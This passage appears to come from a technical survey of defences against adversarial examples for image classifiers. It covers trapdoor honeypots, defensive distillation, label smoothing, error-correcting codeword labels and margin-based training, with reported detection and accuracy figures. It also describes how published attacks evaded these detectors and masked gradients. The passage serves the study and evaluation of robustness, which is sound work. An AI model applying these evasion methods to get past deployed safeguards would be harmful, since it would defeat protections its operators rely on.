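where h(x) stands for the activations and S for the signature. If the signature is (3, 4), activations of (5, 12) score 63/65, or about 0.97, while activations of (1, 0) score 0.6. A threshold of 0.9 would flag only the image that scored 0.97. The defender sets the threshold by measuring ordinary images and deciding what share of them to flag by mistake. This share is the false-positive rate, usually 5% in these experiments.

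The defender can protect every class by giving each one its own trapdoor, a pattern of five 3×3 squares scattered over the image. The system classifies an image, then compares it only with the signature of the predicted class. A face-recognition network learned 1,283 trapdoors, one for each person, and still put at least 97% of images carrying a trapdoor pattern in the intended class. Adding trapdoors lengthened training by up to 50% on two of the four datasets and did not lengthen it on the other two.

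A targeted attack towards "dog" follows the slope that raises the dog output fastest. The trapdoored network has learned to classify any picture with a faint pattern blended in as a dog, so the attack can succeed with a small change that excites the features that respond to the pattern. It does not have to reproduce the pattern, and blending that in can change a pixel by up to 0.1, more than three times the limit of 8/255 that Shan and colleagues set for most of their attacks. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) similarly found that small changes other than the original trigger could activate malicious backdoors by pushing the network's internal features in the same direction as the trigger.

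### What the theorems prove

Shan and colleagues assume that adding the trapdoor to any image outside class t makes the network classify that image as t with a probability of at least 1 − μ, where μ is small. In their first theorem, they conclude that an attack also succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − μ if the attacked image's activations have a cosine similarity close to 1 with those of the same image carrying the trapdoor.

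The second theorem covers attackers whose pictures differ from the defender's. If the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between the two collections of pictures, the bound becomes 1 − (μ + ρ). With μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time.

Both theorems state that an attack will succeed if it is similar to the trapdoor. The detector depends on the converse, that a successful attack will resemble the trapdoor. In the abstract, Shan and colleagues present their analysis as proof of this, but they later acknowledge that it does not show that attackers always follow the trapdoor, and they rely on experiments for that. The proof also treats vectors with a cosine similarity near 1 as nearly equal, but cosine similarity ignores length. For example, (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

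Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, object that an attack will not necessarily move towards a region of wrong answers near an image, because the gradient at the image must also point that way. They built a model that arguably meets the trapdoor's training objective but does not lure attacks. The model combines a classifier with a detector for hidden patterns, and gives the detector more weight when a pattern is stronger.

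### Rejecting an image or recovering its class

A trapdoor adds no outputs to the network, and the wrong answers it attracts are real errors. With the detector switched off, nearly all of Shan and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as on ordinary networks. The classifier itself is therefore no more robust, and its minimal distances may even shrink, since training has added a new weakness. The attacker's task is harder only because the change δ now has to meet two conditions:

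F(x + δ) ≠ y, and cos(h(x + δ), S) ≤ the threshold

where S is the signature of whichever class the network now predicts.

Rejection has drawbacks that a merging step avoids. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the system rejects about 500 of every 10,000 ordinary images. Detecting an attack also doesn't reveal the image's correct class. This is a bigger problem for a self-driving car, which must respond to a road sign right away, than for a website that can send suspicious uploads to a human moderator.

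Trapdoors work better than decoy classes against targeted attacks, which decoy classes struggle to divert. They also cope better with attacks that use a high confidence parameter. When Shan and colleagues raised this parameter, κ, from 0 to 100 in the Carlini-Wagner attack, their detection rate stayed between 97% and 100%. They suggest that an attack optimised for a large margin is less likely to get stuck in a small dip in the loss and more likely to follow the strong shortcut that the trapdoor creates.

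Zhang and colleagues tried to detect attacks and recover the right class by adding the outputs of a watermark decoder, a network that recognises faint hidden patterns, to those of the classifier. Each class has its own watermark. An attack that raises the combined output for "dog" also tends to strengthen the dog watermark, while one that lowers the output for "cat" tends to weaken the cat watermark. These changes can reveal both the attack and the original class.

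On CIFAR-10, DeepFool fooled the combined network on 99.5% of images. The detector caught 98.1% of these, and a recovery step found the right class for 99.1% of the images caught. Recovery was much less reliable for some other attacks. Against a targeted attack that changes only a few pixels, the detector caught 92.9% of successful attempts, but the recovery step found the right class for only 10.9% of those caught. Zhang and colleagues concede that an attacker with full access could separate the classifier from the decoder and attack it alone, so they propose disguising where the two join.

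### Detection rates

Shan and colleagues tested six targeted attacks on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and YouTube Face. Carlini-Wagner and Elastic Net search for small changes, which Elastic Net measures by a mixture of L1 and L2. The other four attacks had an L∞ limit of 8/255. The table gives the share of attacks detected at a 5% false-positive rate when every class has a trapdoor.

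| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | Elastic Net | PGD | Accuracy on unaltered images: ordinary network | Accuracy on unaltered images: with trapdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% | 100% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| GTSRB | 95.6% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 95.0% | 100% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| YouTube Face | 94.0% | 100% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 95.9% |

Detection rates for the other three attacks were between 96.7% and 100%. When Shan and colleagues allowed only 2% false positives, the lowest detection rate for any attack on any dataset was 88.3%.

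On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the detector caught every fixed-budget attack but missed 2% to 5% of the minimum-perturbation attacks. A search for the smallest change may sometimes find a natural weakness closer than the trapdoor. This explanation fits a later test by Shan and colleagues, in which the Carlini-Wagner attack avoided the trapdoor more often when it took much smaller steps.

### Attackers who know about the trapdoor

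Shan and colleagues also considered attackers who know that the network has trapdoors, and others who know the exact trapdoor pattern and its signature. All of these attackers have the network's parameters, but not the training data or the detector.

An attacker who knows the pattern can retrain a copy of the network to ignore it, attack the copy, and send the resulting images to the real system. On traffic signs, the detector recognised only 7.4% of these images. But no more than 6.7% of them fooled the trapdoored network on any dataset. Images made on the network as it was before the defender added trapdoors fooled the defended one at most 3% of the time.

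Low transfer is weak evidence that the trapdoor helps against the Carlini-Wagner attack at its default κ of 0, because images made with that setting often fail to fool other networks even without a trapdoor.

The remaining tests changed the Carlini-Wagner attack so that it would avoid the trapdoor in the traffic-sign network:

| Change to the attack | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Effect on the L2 change |
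| --- | --- | --- |
| Much smaller search steps | 80.8% | not given |
| No penalty on the size of the change | 90.3% | about 10 times larger |
| A penalty on similarity to the known trapdoor | 76.6% | 6.3 times larger |

Training with more patterned images raised the detection rate against small steps to 92.3%. Shan and colleagues concluded that even an attacker with perfect knowledge of the trapdoor gained little from avoiding it.

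### How two attacks evaded the detector

Shan and colleagues gave Nicholas Carlini early access to their code, and he defeated the basic version of the defence in two and a half hours (*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, 2020). He kept to the original L∞ limit of 8/255, and the detector caught none of his attacked images at a false-positive rate of 10%.

Carlini also reported the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Shan and colleagues had reported at least 0.97 for every attack and dataset. Carlini reduced it to 0.02, so an attacked image almost always resembled the trapdoor less than an ordinary image did.

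Carlini started with a loss that rewards misclassification and penalises similarity to the signature. With a suitable weight between the two terms, this loss alone reduced the AUC to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same kind of loss, and Carlini could not explain why theirs had failed.

The weight is hard to choose for the same reason as the constant c in a minimum-perturbation attack. Carlini's stronger attack avoids this problem by optimising one goal at a time. While the classifier still classifies the image correctly, each step moves the image towards an error without increasing its similarity to the trapdoor. Once the classifier misclassifies it, the attack reduces that similarity.

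An attacker who doesn't know the signature can still estimate it by running ordinary attacks on the network and averaging the activations they produce, because these attacks fall into the trapdoor. The estimate should be more accurate when the trapdoor catches more of the attacks.

Shan and colleagues amended the defence before publication. The detector now compares a random sample of neurons, which can come from several layers, and the defender can plant more than one trapdoor per class. The researchers had already found that about 900 neurons from almost anywhere beyond the first two layers were enough to detect more than 96% of ordinary attacks on the traffic-sign network. They called their results for the amended version preliminary, and Carlini did not test that version.

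Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, tested the defence with random neurons. Carlini was one of the team, and their attack develops his method of keeping progress on one goal from undoing progress on the other. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, each towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and counted an attack as successful only if it reached that class and passed the detector:

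| L∞ limit | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100% | 93% |
| 0.031 (8/255) | 100% | 92% |

The original evaluation had put the success rate at 2%. At a 50% false positive rate, the defender rejects half of all ordinary images and still misses more than 90% of attacks. The detector worked as designed against a simple one-step attack, with an AUC of 0.994, so a faulty copy of the defence is unlikely to explain the misses. Shan and colleagues also confirmed that the new images evaded their detector.

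The random sampling probably failed because the signature is redundant. If almost any sample of neurons can reveal the trapdoor, an attack that removes the resemblance to the signature across the whole network also removes it from almost any sample. Bryniarski and colleagues mention the random neurons when they describe the defence, but not several trapdoors per class.

He, Zhu and colleagues tested several configurations and variants of the trapdoor defence in *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*, and report that their black-box attack evades them. To get a picture of a cat classified as a dog, the attack looks for a change that gives the picture activations like those of ordinary dog pictures. A detector that relies on those activations cannot flag the altered picture without also flagging pictures of real dogs. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) used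 the same approach to evade a trapdoor defence for text classifiers.

### Later uses of honeypots

Recent research on image classifiers has applied the honeypot idea to other threats. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence for a network whose training data an attacker has poisoned. The defender trains the network with an extra branch that offers an easy shortcut, which absorbs the association between the attacker's trigger and the wrong label. Cutting off the branch after training removes the backdoor. The trap acts during training, so it does not depend on where a later search for adversarial examples ends.

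Honeypots are also used against model theft, in which someone trains a copy of a network on its outputs. According to *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes such a honeypot for language models, the earlier HoneypotNet (2025) plants a backdoor that becomes active only in the stolen copy, so the owner can identify the copy.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a way to detect adversarial images without a planted pattern. Its detector is guaranteed to flag every change within a chosen L2 budget that alters the prediction on a correctly classified image, however the attacker found it.

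A Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the gaps between logits can change, makes such guarantees possible. In the two-pixel example from the section on attacks, the score changes by at most 5 per unit of L2 distance, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 who crosses the boundary ends up with a score within 0.5 of zero. A detector that flags every score between −0.5 and 0.5 catches all such attacks, but it also rejects every ordinary picture within 0.1 of the boundary.

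## Softened and recoded labels

Defensive distillation, label smoothing and codeword labels change only what the network learns to output for each training image. They leave the images unchanged and, unlike decoy classes and trapdoors, add nothing new for an attack to find.

Distillation and label smoothing use soft labels, which spread probability over several classes instead of giving it all to one. The cross-entropy loss −Σ qₖ log pₖ is lowest when the network's probability pₖ for each class k equals the label's probability qₖ. The logit of the correct class y then exceeds that of class k by log(q_y/qₖ). With a one-hot label, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows, so the gap has no finite optimum.

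A soft label controls only how far the correct class's score leads the others, not how fast that lead shrinks as the image changes. If the lead and the rate at which it shrinks both fall to a tenth of their original values, the decision boundary stays in the same place.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress networks by training a small network on a large one's output probabilities. These carry more information than the correct class alone. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) turned the method into a defence by using two networks of the same size.

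The method adds a constant T, the temperature, to softmax:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures even out the probabilities. At T = 20, the chicken picture's 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog become 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32. The defender then takes four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
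2. Run every training image through it at that temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the output probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. They expected the trained network to keep this lower sensitivity when the temperature returned to 1, though they said this needed further analysis.

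Distillation divides the logits by the temperature T during training, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

Suppose the distilled network gives the chicken picture its original probabilities at T = 100. The chicken logit must then exceed the cat logit by 120 instead of 1.2. At T = 1, cat's probability is e⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores cat's probability as 0 and chicken's as exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so an untargeted attack that tries to raise the loss has no direction to follow. The gradients of the probabilities are also zero, which stops attacks that use those instead.

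The attack that Papernot and colleagues used does follow them. It ranks pixels by their effect on the output probabilities, then changes a few of them by a large amount. They aimed it at each of the nine wrong classes for 100 test images per dataset, and let it alter up to 112 input values. Its success rate fell steeply with the temperature:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
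| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 points. Papernot and colleagues also measured the average size of the gradients for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. They took this as a sign that the classifier was smoother, but numbers that small are near the limit of what 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

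The Carlini-Wagner attacks use logits, whose gradients do not vanish. They succeeded on every image tested against networks distilled at T = 100, under L0, L2 and L∞. For random targets, the average L2 change rose from 1.76 on an ordinary network to 2.2 on a distilled one for MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 for CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have moved some boundaries outwards, but not nearly far enough to explain a success rate of 5%.

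Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack succeeded less often at higher temperatures, as Papernot and colleagues had found. The new attack's average L2 distance was almost unrelated to temperature, with a correlation of −0.05.

Dividing the logits by T before softmax restores the gradients, and the method of Szegedy and colleagues then works again. DeepFool had also failed, which Carlini and Wagner attribute to the same zero gradients. This implies that the version they tested used probabilities, because the factor of 100 cancels out of DeepFool's formula when it uses logits.

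Zero gradients do not explain every failure. A version of the pixel-ranking attack that uses logits also failed because it gives a change in the logit of a very unlikely class as much weight as a change in the logit of a leading class. Larger logits make this problem worse. An attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient still failed after the logits were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

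They also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients, by submitting high-confidence adversarial images made on an ordinary MNIST network. Nearly all of these images worked at κ = 40, whereas κ = 20 had been enough between two ordinary networks.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing needs neither a second network nor a temperature. The standard formula, as given in *MaxSup* (2025), is

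qₖ = (1 − α)·yₖ + α/K

where y is the one-hot label, K is the number of classes and α sets the amount of smoothing. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the correct class leads every other class by log 91, or about 4.5 logits. At α = 0.9 the label is 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others, and the ideal lead is only 0.75.

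Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, wrote the label more generally as (1 − α)·y + α·q′, where q′ says how to divide the removed probability among the wrong classes. They compared four choices of q′. For the chicken picture, with logits of 1.0 for cat and 0.3 for dog, α = 0.1 gives these labels:

| Variant | Where the removed probability goes | Chicken | Cat | Dog |
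| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | equally to all wrong classes | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | to the class with the lowest logit | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Boltzmann (temperature 1) | to all wrong classes, more to those with lower logits | 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Second-best | to the wrong class with the highest logit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

In every variant except the standard one, the label changes during training as the network's logits change. The adversarial variant is so named because it uses the label with the highest loss among all those that keep at least 1 − α on the correct class; it does not use attacked images. The adversarial and second-best variants produce two-hot labels, like DUCAT's, but the other class is a real one, so an attack that reaches it causes a misclassification.

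The smoothed loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the correct class's lead. In the adversarial variant, the penalty is α times the lead over the lowest logit. For the chicken picture, the smoothed loss is 0.37 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.56. Goibert and Dohmatob argue that the penalty makes the network less confident and reduces the differences between the gradients of its logits, so an attack has to change the image more. That conclusion would follow if the lead stayed the same, but smoothing also reduces the lead.

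They tested untargeted attacks on small and medium-sized networks. The table gives accuracy at α = 0.4:

| Training | MNIST: DeepFool | MNIST: Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10: DeepFool | CIFAR-10: Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hot labels | 5.0% | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Standard smoothing | 38.0% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial smoothing | 52.9% | 8.4% | 33% (possibly a misprint for 3.3%) | 20.5% |
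| Boltzmann smoothing | 50.0% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 23.1% |
| Second-best smoothing | 30.5% | 47.4% | 6.4% | 10.6% |
| Adversarial training | 57.1% | 44.2% | – | – |

Goibert and Dohmatob conclude that smoothing generally improves robustness without lengthening training. But they set no limit on the size of the change that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner could make, so an accuracy well above zero mostly shows that the search failed. On MNIST, DeepFool failed on about half the images for the network trained with adversarial smoothing, while Carlini-Wagner fooled the same network on more than 90%. The CIFAR-10 figures for Carlini-Wagner come from a search that was too short, and Goibert and Dohmatob acknowledge in a footnote that more iterations would have broken those models. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, no smoothing variant kept more than 1.4% accuracy under either attack.

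A year later Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, tested smoothing with a wider range of attacks. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network with standard smoothing at α = 0.9, the value that gave the best results under PGD, and compared it with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training:

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
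| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD aimed at different wrong classes, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes (part of AutoAttack) | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from starting points that vary the outputs, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD images made on an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

All these attacks had the same L∞ limit of 8/255. Label smoothing looks far better than adversarial training under ordinary 20-step PGD, but searches with a different starting point found errors within that limit on at least 99.85% of the test images for the network trained with label smoothing.

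The smoothed network's accuracy under PGD also rose when the attack took more, smaller steps, which normally make it at least as damaging. Adversarial images made on an ordinary network fooled the smoothed network far more often than images made on the smoothed network itself. With adversarial training, the direct attack was much stronger than the transferred images, as is usual.

The smoothed network's accuracy depended heavily on the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Many evaluations use that name for PGD run with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which left accuracy at 74.10%. The original L2 algorithm, with changes limited to 140/255, left it at 37.83% when the search started from the image itself and at 8.49% when it started from a black image. The two versions use different distance measures, so these results do not isolate the effect of the algorithm, but changing the starting point alone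 lowered accuracy by 29 points.

Fu and colleagues conclude that label smoothing leads gradient-based attacks into poor local solutions but does not provide stable robustness. They could not explain why. They still consider it worth trying where a quick, low level of defence is enough, because it needs almost no extra computation and hardly reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

### Codeword labels

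A codeword label replaces an image's list of class probabilities with its class's own string of numbers. The network learns to reproduce this string, and a decoding step picks the class whose codeword best matches the network's output.

*Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018) gives each class a random codeword of 128 numbers between −1 and 1. A tanh function keeps the network's 128 outputs in the same range. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the outputs and the correct class's codeword, and the predicted class is the one whose codeword is nearest to the outputs.

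On CIFAR-10, this network kept about 58% accuracy under the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack and under DeepFool, compared with 2% and 3% for an ordinary network. Squared-error loss with one-hot labels gave only 4% to 8%, so most of the gain came from the codewords. DeepFool's result was the same after 10 and 40 steps, which suggests that it had stalled.

The ordinary Carlini-Wagner loss makes little sense here because it treats the largest output as the predicted class, and none of the 128 outputs stands for a class. Saito and Roy therefore wrote a version that compares distances to the codewords. With random targets, it succeeded 87% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 77% on MNIST, compared with 36% and 0.6% for the unmodified attack. They point out that the codeword network still resisted better than an ordinary one, which the attack fooled every time. However, they ran only five rounds of 1,000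 steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of 10,000 in their comparison of losses.

Error-correcting output codes use codewords that differ from one another in as many places as possible, like the codes that protect messages from transmission errors. In Verma and Swami's 2019 design, each codeword has 16 values of +1 or −1, and any two codewords differ in eight places. If up to three outputs have the wrong sign, the correct codeword is still the nearest. Several separate networks each produce part of the codeword, so an attacker has to mislead more than one of them.

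To decode the outputs, the classifier multiplies them element by element with each class's codeword and adds up the products to get that class's score. For example, a shorter code might use (1, 1, 1, 1) for cat, (1, −1, 1, −1) for chicken and (1, 1, −1, −1) for dog. If the outputs are (0.9, −0.8, 0.7, −0.9), chicken scores 3.3, dog 0.3 and cat −0.1. The classifier then sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total, which gives chicken a probability of 0.92.

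Verma and Swami reported that the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 29% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 100% with one-hot labels. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, tested a similar system with targeted attacks, which are normally harder. A Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to compare the classes' decoded scores succeeded 92.6% of the time. A new attack that skips the decoding and pushes the raw outputs one at a time towards the target's codeword succeeded 98.6% of the time. Judging by the reported signal-to-noise ratios, its changes to the images were about a fifth larger than those needed on an ordinary network. On traffic signs, the new attack succeeded 93.3% of the time and the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack 42.3%.

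In their review of thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues attacked Verma and Swami's system and traced its apparent strength to the way the code combined the networks. The code put the outputs through a sigmoid function, took a logarithm and applied softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. Each operation is harmless in theory, but together they lose so much numerical precision that the gradients become unreliable.

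Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used the Carlini-Wagner loss, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 57% to below 20% at an L∞ limit of 0.031. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class, reduced accuracy to below 5%.

A defence that trains the network to place each image near a fixed point assigned to its class has a related weakness. The network's largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, a pattern reminiscent of distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant helped the attack only a little, lowering accuracy from 24% to 18%. Directly minimising the distance to another class's point lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

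Researchers still work on such codes. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the codewords as a defence against adversarial examples.

### Gradient masking and decoys

All three defences can produce gradient masking, which has an exact meaning in terms of minimal distance. A defence masks gradients when two conditions hold:

- Attacks that follow gradients return larger changes than before, or fail, although the minimal distance d* has not grown to match.
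- The attack fails because the gradients of its loss are zero, numerically unreliable or point away from nearby errors, even though the loss correctly measures progress towards a wrong final answer.

Distillation produces zero gradients, and the error-correcting code produced unreliable ones. Label smoothing leaves gradients that an attack can easily compute, but following them often fails to produce an adversarial example. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) had already described defensive distillation as an example of gradient masking.

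A decoy class does not meet the second condition. The gradients work well, but they lead the attack to a harmless label because the loss counts the decoy as an error. The attacker has to redefine success to exclude the decoy, as Yu and colleagues did for DUCAT. For label smoothing, the attack's definition of success was already correct, and Fu and colleagues had to change the search instead.

Codewords can give an attack the wrong goal and can also cause faulty gradients. The unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack had the wrong goal when applied to Saito and Roy's network. The same happens with a decoy class, but this network had no harmless label for the attack to reach. Verma and Swami's system had faulty gradients as well.

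Accuracy at very large perturbation limits can reveal gradient masking even when no attack has yet succeeded. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.5 and argued that the rapid decline to that level ruled out masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the result indicated masking, because an attacker with that limit can turn every pixel mid-grey. All images then become identical, and no classifier can do better than guess, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

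Goibert and Dohmatob's results show a similar pattern. An MNIST network trained with almost unsmoothed labels (α = 0.005) kept 81.7% accuracy under a multi-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2, and 81.5% when the limit was 0.4. Over the same range, the accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell from 94.0% to 49.8%. Even a robust network should lose accuracy when the limit doubles, so the nearly constant accuracy of the first network suggests that the attack had stopped making progress.

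### Soft labels within adversarial training

Smoothing labels seems to help when the network also trains on attacked images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes well-chosen soft labels as an established way to improve adversarial training. They also reduce robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. One common method combines the ordinary loss with a term that pulls the network's outputs on an attacked image towards those of a teacher network. This resembles defensive distillation, but training on attacked images pushes the network to move its decision boundaries. According to the paper, there is still no unified explanation of why soft labels help.

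Memorisation probably contributes to the fall in accuracy on attacked test images during adversarial training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images through adversarial training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the network began to fit attacked versions of the hardest images, and its accuracy on attacked test images started to fall rapidly. Its accuracy on the easiest images did not change. The effect grew with the attack budget used in training and was slight in ordinary training.

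Lee and colleagues conclude that the network fits these hard images only by memorising their labels. Removing the images from training can raise robust accuracy, but choosing a cutoff for difficulty is hard. Lee and colleagues instead smooth each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, and report better robustness across several datasets and training methods. The reasoning is similar to that behind DUCAT's two-hot labels.

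In Fu and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing without adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75% but added almost no real robustness. An improvement measured only with PGD may therefore not reflect real robustness.

Soft labels can also make adversarial training more stable. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) proves that soft labels lower a bound on how abruptly the adversarial loss can change. Combined with a loss that balances unaltered and attacked images, they improved a fast form of adversarial training against L0 attacks. The soft labels were either a running average of the network's earlier predictions or its current prediction on the unaltered image.

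The best amount of smoothing may differ between classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) examines varying the amount by class to reduce differences in robustness between classes, which an average over the whole test set can hide.

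## Training that moves the boundary away

Some defences try to increase the minimal distance itself, so that even a perfect attack has to make a larger change. The best known is adversarial training, whose min-max objective lowers the loss on the worst change within a fixed budget. Nobody can compute that worst change exactly, so training usually approximates it with a few steps of PGD. The budget is the same for every image, and the minimal distance does not appear in the objective. Deep Defense, DDN training and MMA training instead use the smallest change that fools the network on each image.

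### A one-pixel example

Suppose that pictures have a single pixel with value x. A classifier answers "chicken" if x is below a boundary t and "dog" if it is above, with the probability

p(chicken) = 1 / (1 + exp(−100(t − x)))

The training set has a picture of a chicken at 0.4 and a picture of a dog at 0.8, and the boundary is at 0.5. The classifier classifies both correctly. The chicken's minimal distance to the boundary is 0.1 and the dog's is 0.3.

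A training step on a picture of a chicken moves the boundary to the right by the step size times 100 times the probability of "dog". For the unaltered picture, that probability is 0.000045, so with a step size of 0.001 the boundary moves by less than 0.00001. Adding an identical copy with the same label only doubles this movement. Adding a copy with a decoy label, as in Target Training, also doubles it, because the part of the copy's loss that concerns the merged classes is the same.

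An attack with a budget of 0.15 moves the chicken to 0.55, where the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.993. One training step on this picture, labelled "chicken", moves the boundary by 0.099. The chicken's minimal distance is then 0.199 and the dog's is 0.201. The attacked dog, at 0.65, was already on the correct side of the boundary, so it had almost no effect.

### Deep Defense

In 2018, Yan, Guo and Zhang, in *Deep Defense*, added the distance to the training loss directly. They minimise

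Σ L + λ Σ exp(−cρ) over correctly classified pictures + λ Σ exp(dρ) over misclassified ones

where ρ = ‖Δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ is the size of the change that DeepFool finds, relative to the picture itself, and λ, c and d are constants. The exponential makes training concentrate on vulnerable pictures. At c = 25, the value for their smaller CIFAR-10 network, raising ρ by a given amount lowers the loss about seven times as much for a picture at 0.02 as for one at 0.10. For a misclassified picture the sign is reversed, since a closer boundary may make the mistake easier to correct.

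Training on this term requires knowing how DeepFool's result changes with the network's parameters. DeepFool computes each step from the network's outputs and gradients, so Yan and colleagues wrote the steps as extra layers that run the network in reverse and share its parameters, which lets ordinary training differentiate through the whole attack. A simpler method by Elsayed and colleagues uses only the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary at the original image, which is the logit gap divided by the size of its gradient. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) explain in *Does simple trump complex?* that this method also treats the denominator as a constant, because differentiating it would take too much computation.

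On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, fine-tuning with Deep Defense raised the mean ρ from 0.026 to 0.053, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 79.7% to 81.7%. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of DeepFool images with correct labels gave a mean ρ of only 0.031. On a more accurate network, Deep Defense raised ρ from 0.042 to 0.056.

Yan and colleagues measured these distances with DeepFool, the same attack they had used in training, and DeepFool can greatly overestimate them. When Rony and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the median L2 distance was 0.424 with DeepFool but 0.122 when they took the smallest change found by any of three attacks. If DeepFool's distance doubles after training, the boundary could have moved away, but DeepFool could also have become worse at finding the nearest point on it. The other main test used a single step along the gradient, which is also a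 weak attack. RobustBench lists no score for Deep Defense on CIFAR-10, so the method is hard to compare with later ones.

### DDN training

Rony and colleagues developed DDN partly because the Carlini-Wagner attack was too slow to use in training. Their objective is the ordinary loss on attacked images,

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x̃, y) ]

where x̃ is the closest adversarial example that DDN finds in 100 steps. If the change is larger than a set limit, they shrink it to that limit. DDN training thus uses the nearest error, whereas adversarial training uses the worst one within the budget. For CIFAR-10 the limit was an L2 distance of 1. They trained the network on unaltered images for 200 epochs, then on attacked images for 30.

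The table compares the resulting network with an undefended network and the public network of Mądry and colleagues. For each image, it uses the smallest change found by any of three attacks, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and DDN with 1,000 steps.

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Median L2 distance | Accuracy at L2 0.5 | Accuracy at L2 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | – | 0.122 | 0.1% | 0% |
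| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 0.580 | 56.1% | 24.4% |
| DDN training | 89.0% | 0.815 | 67.6% | 39.9% |

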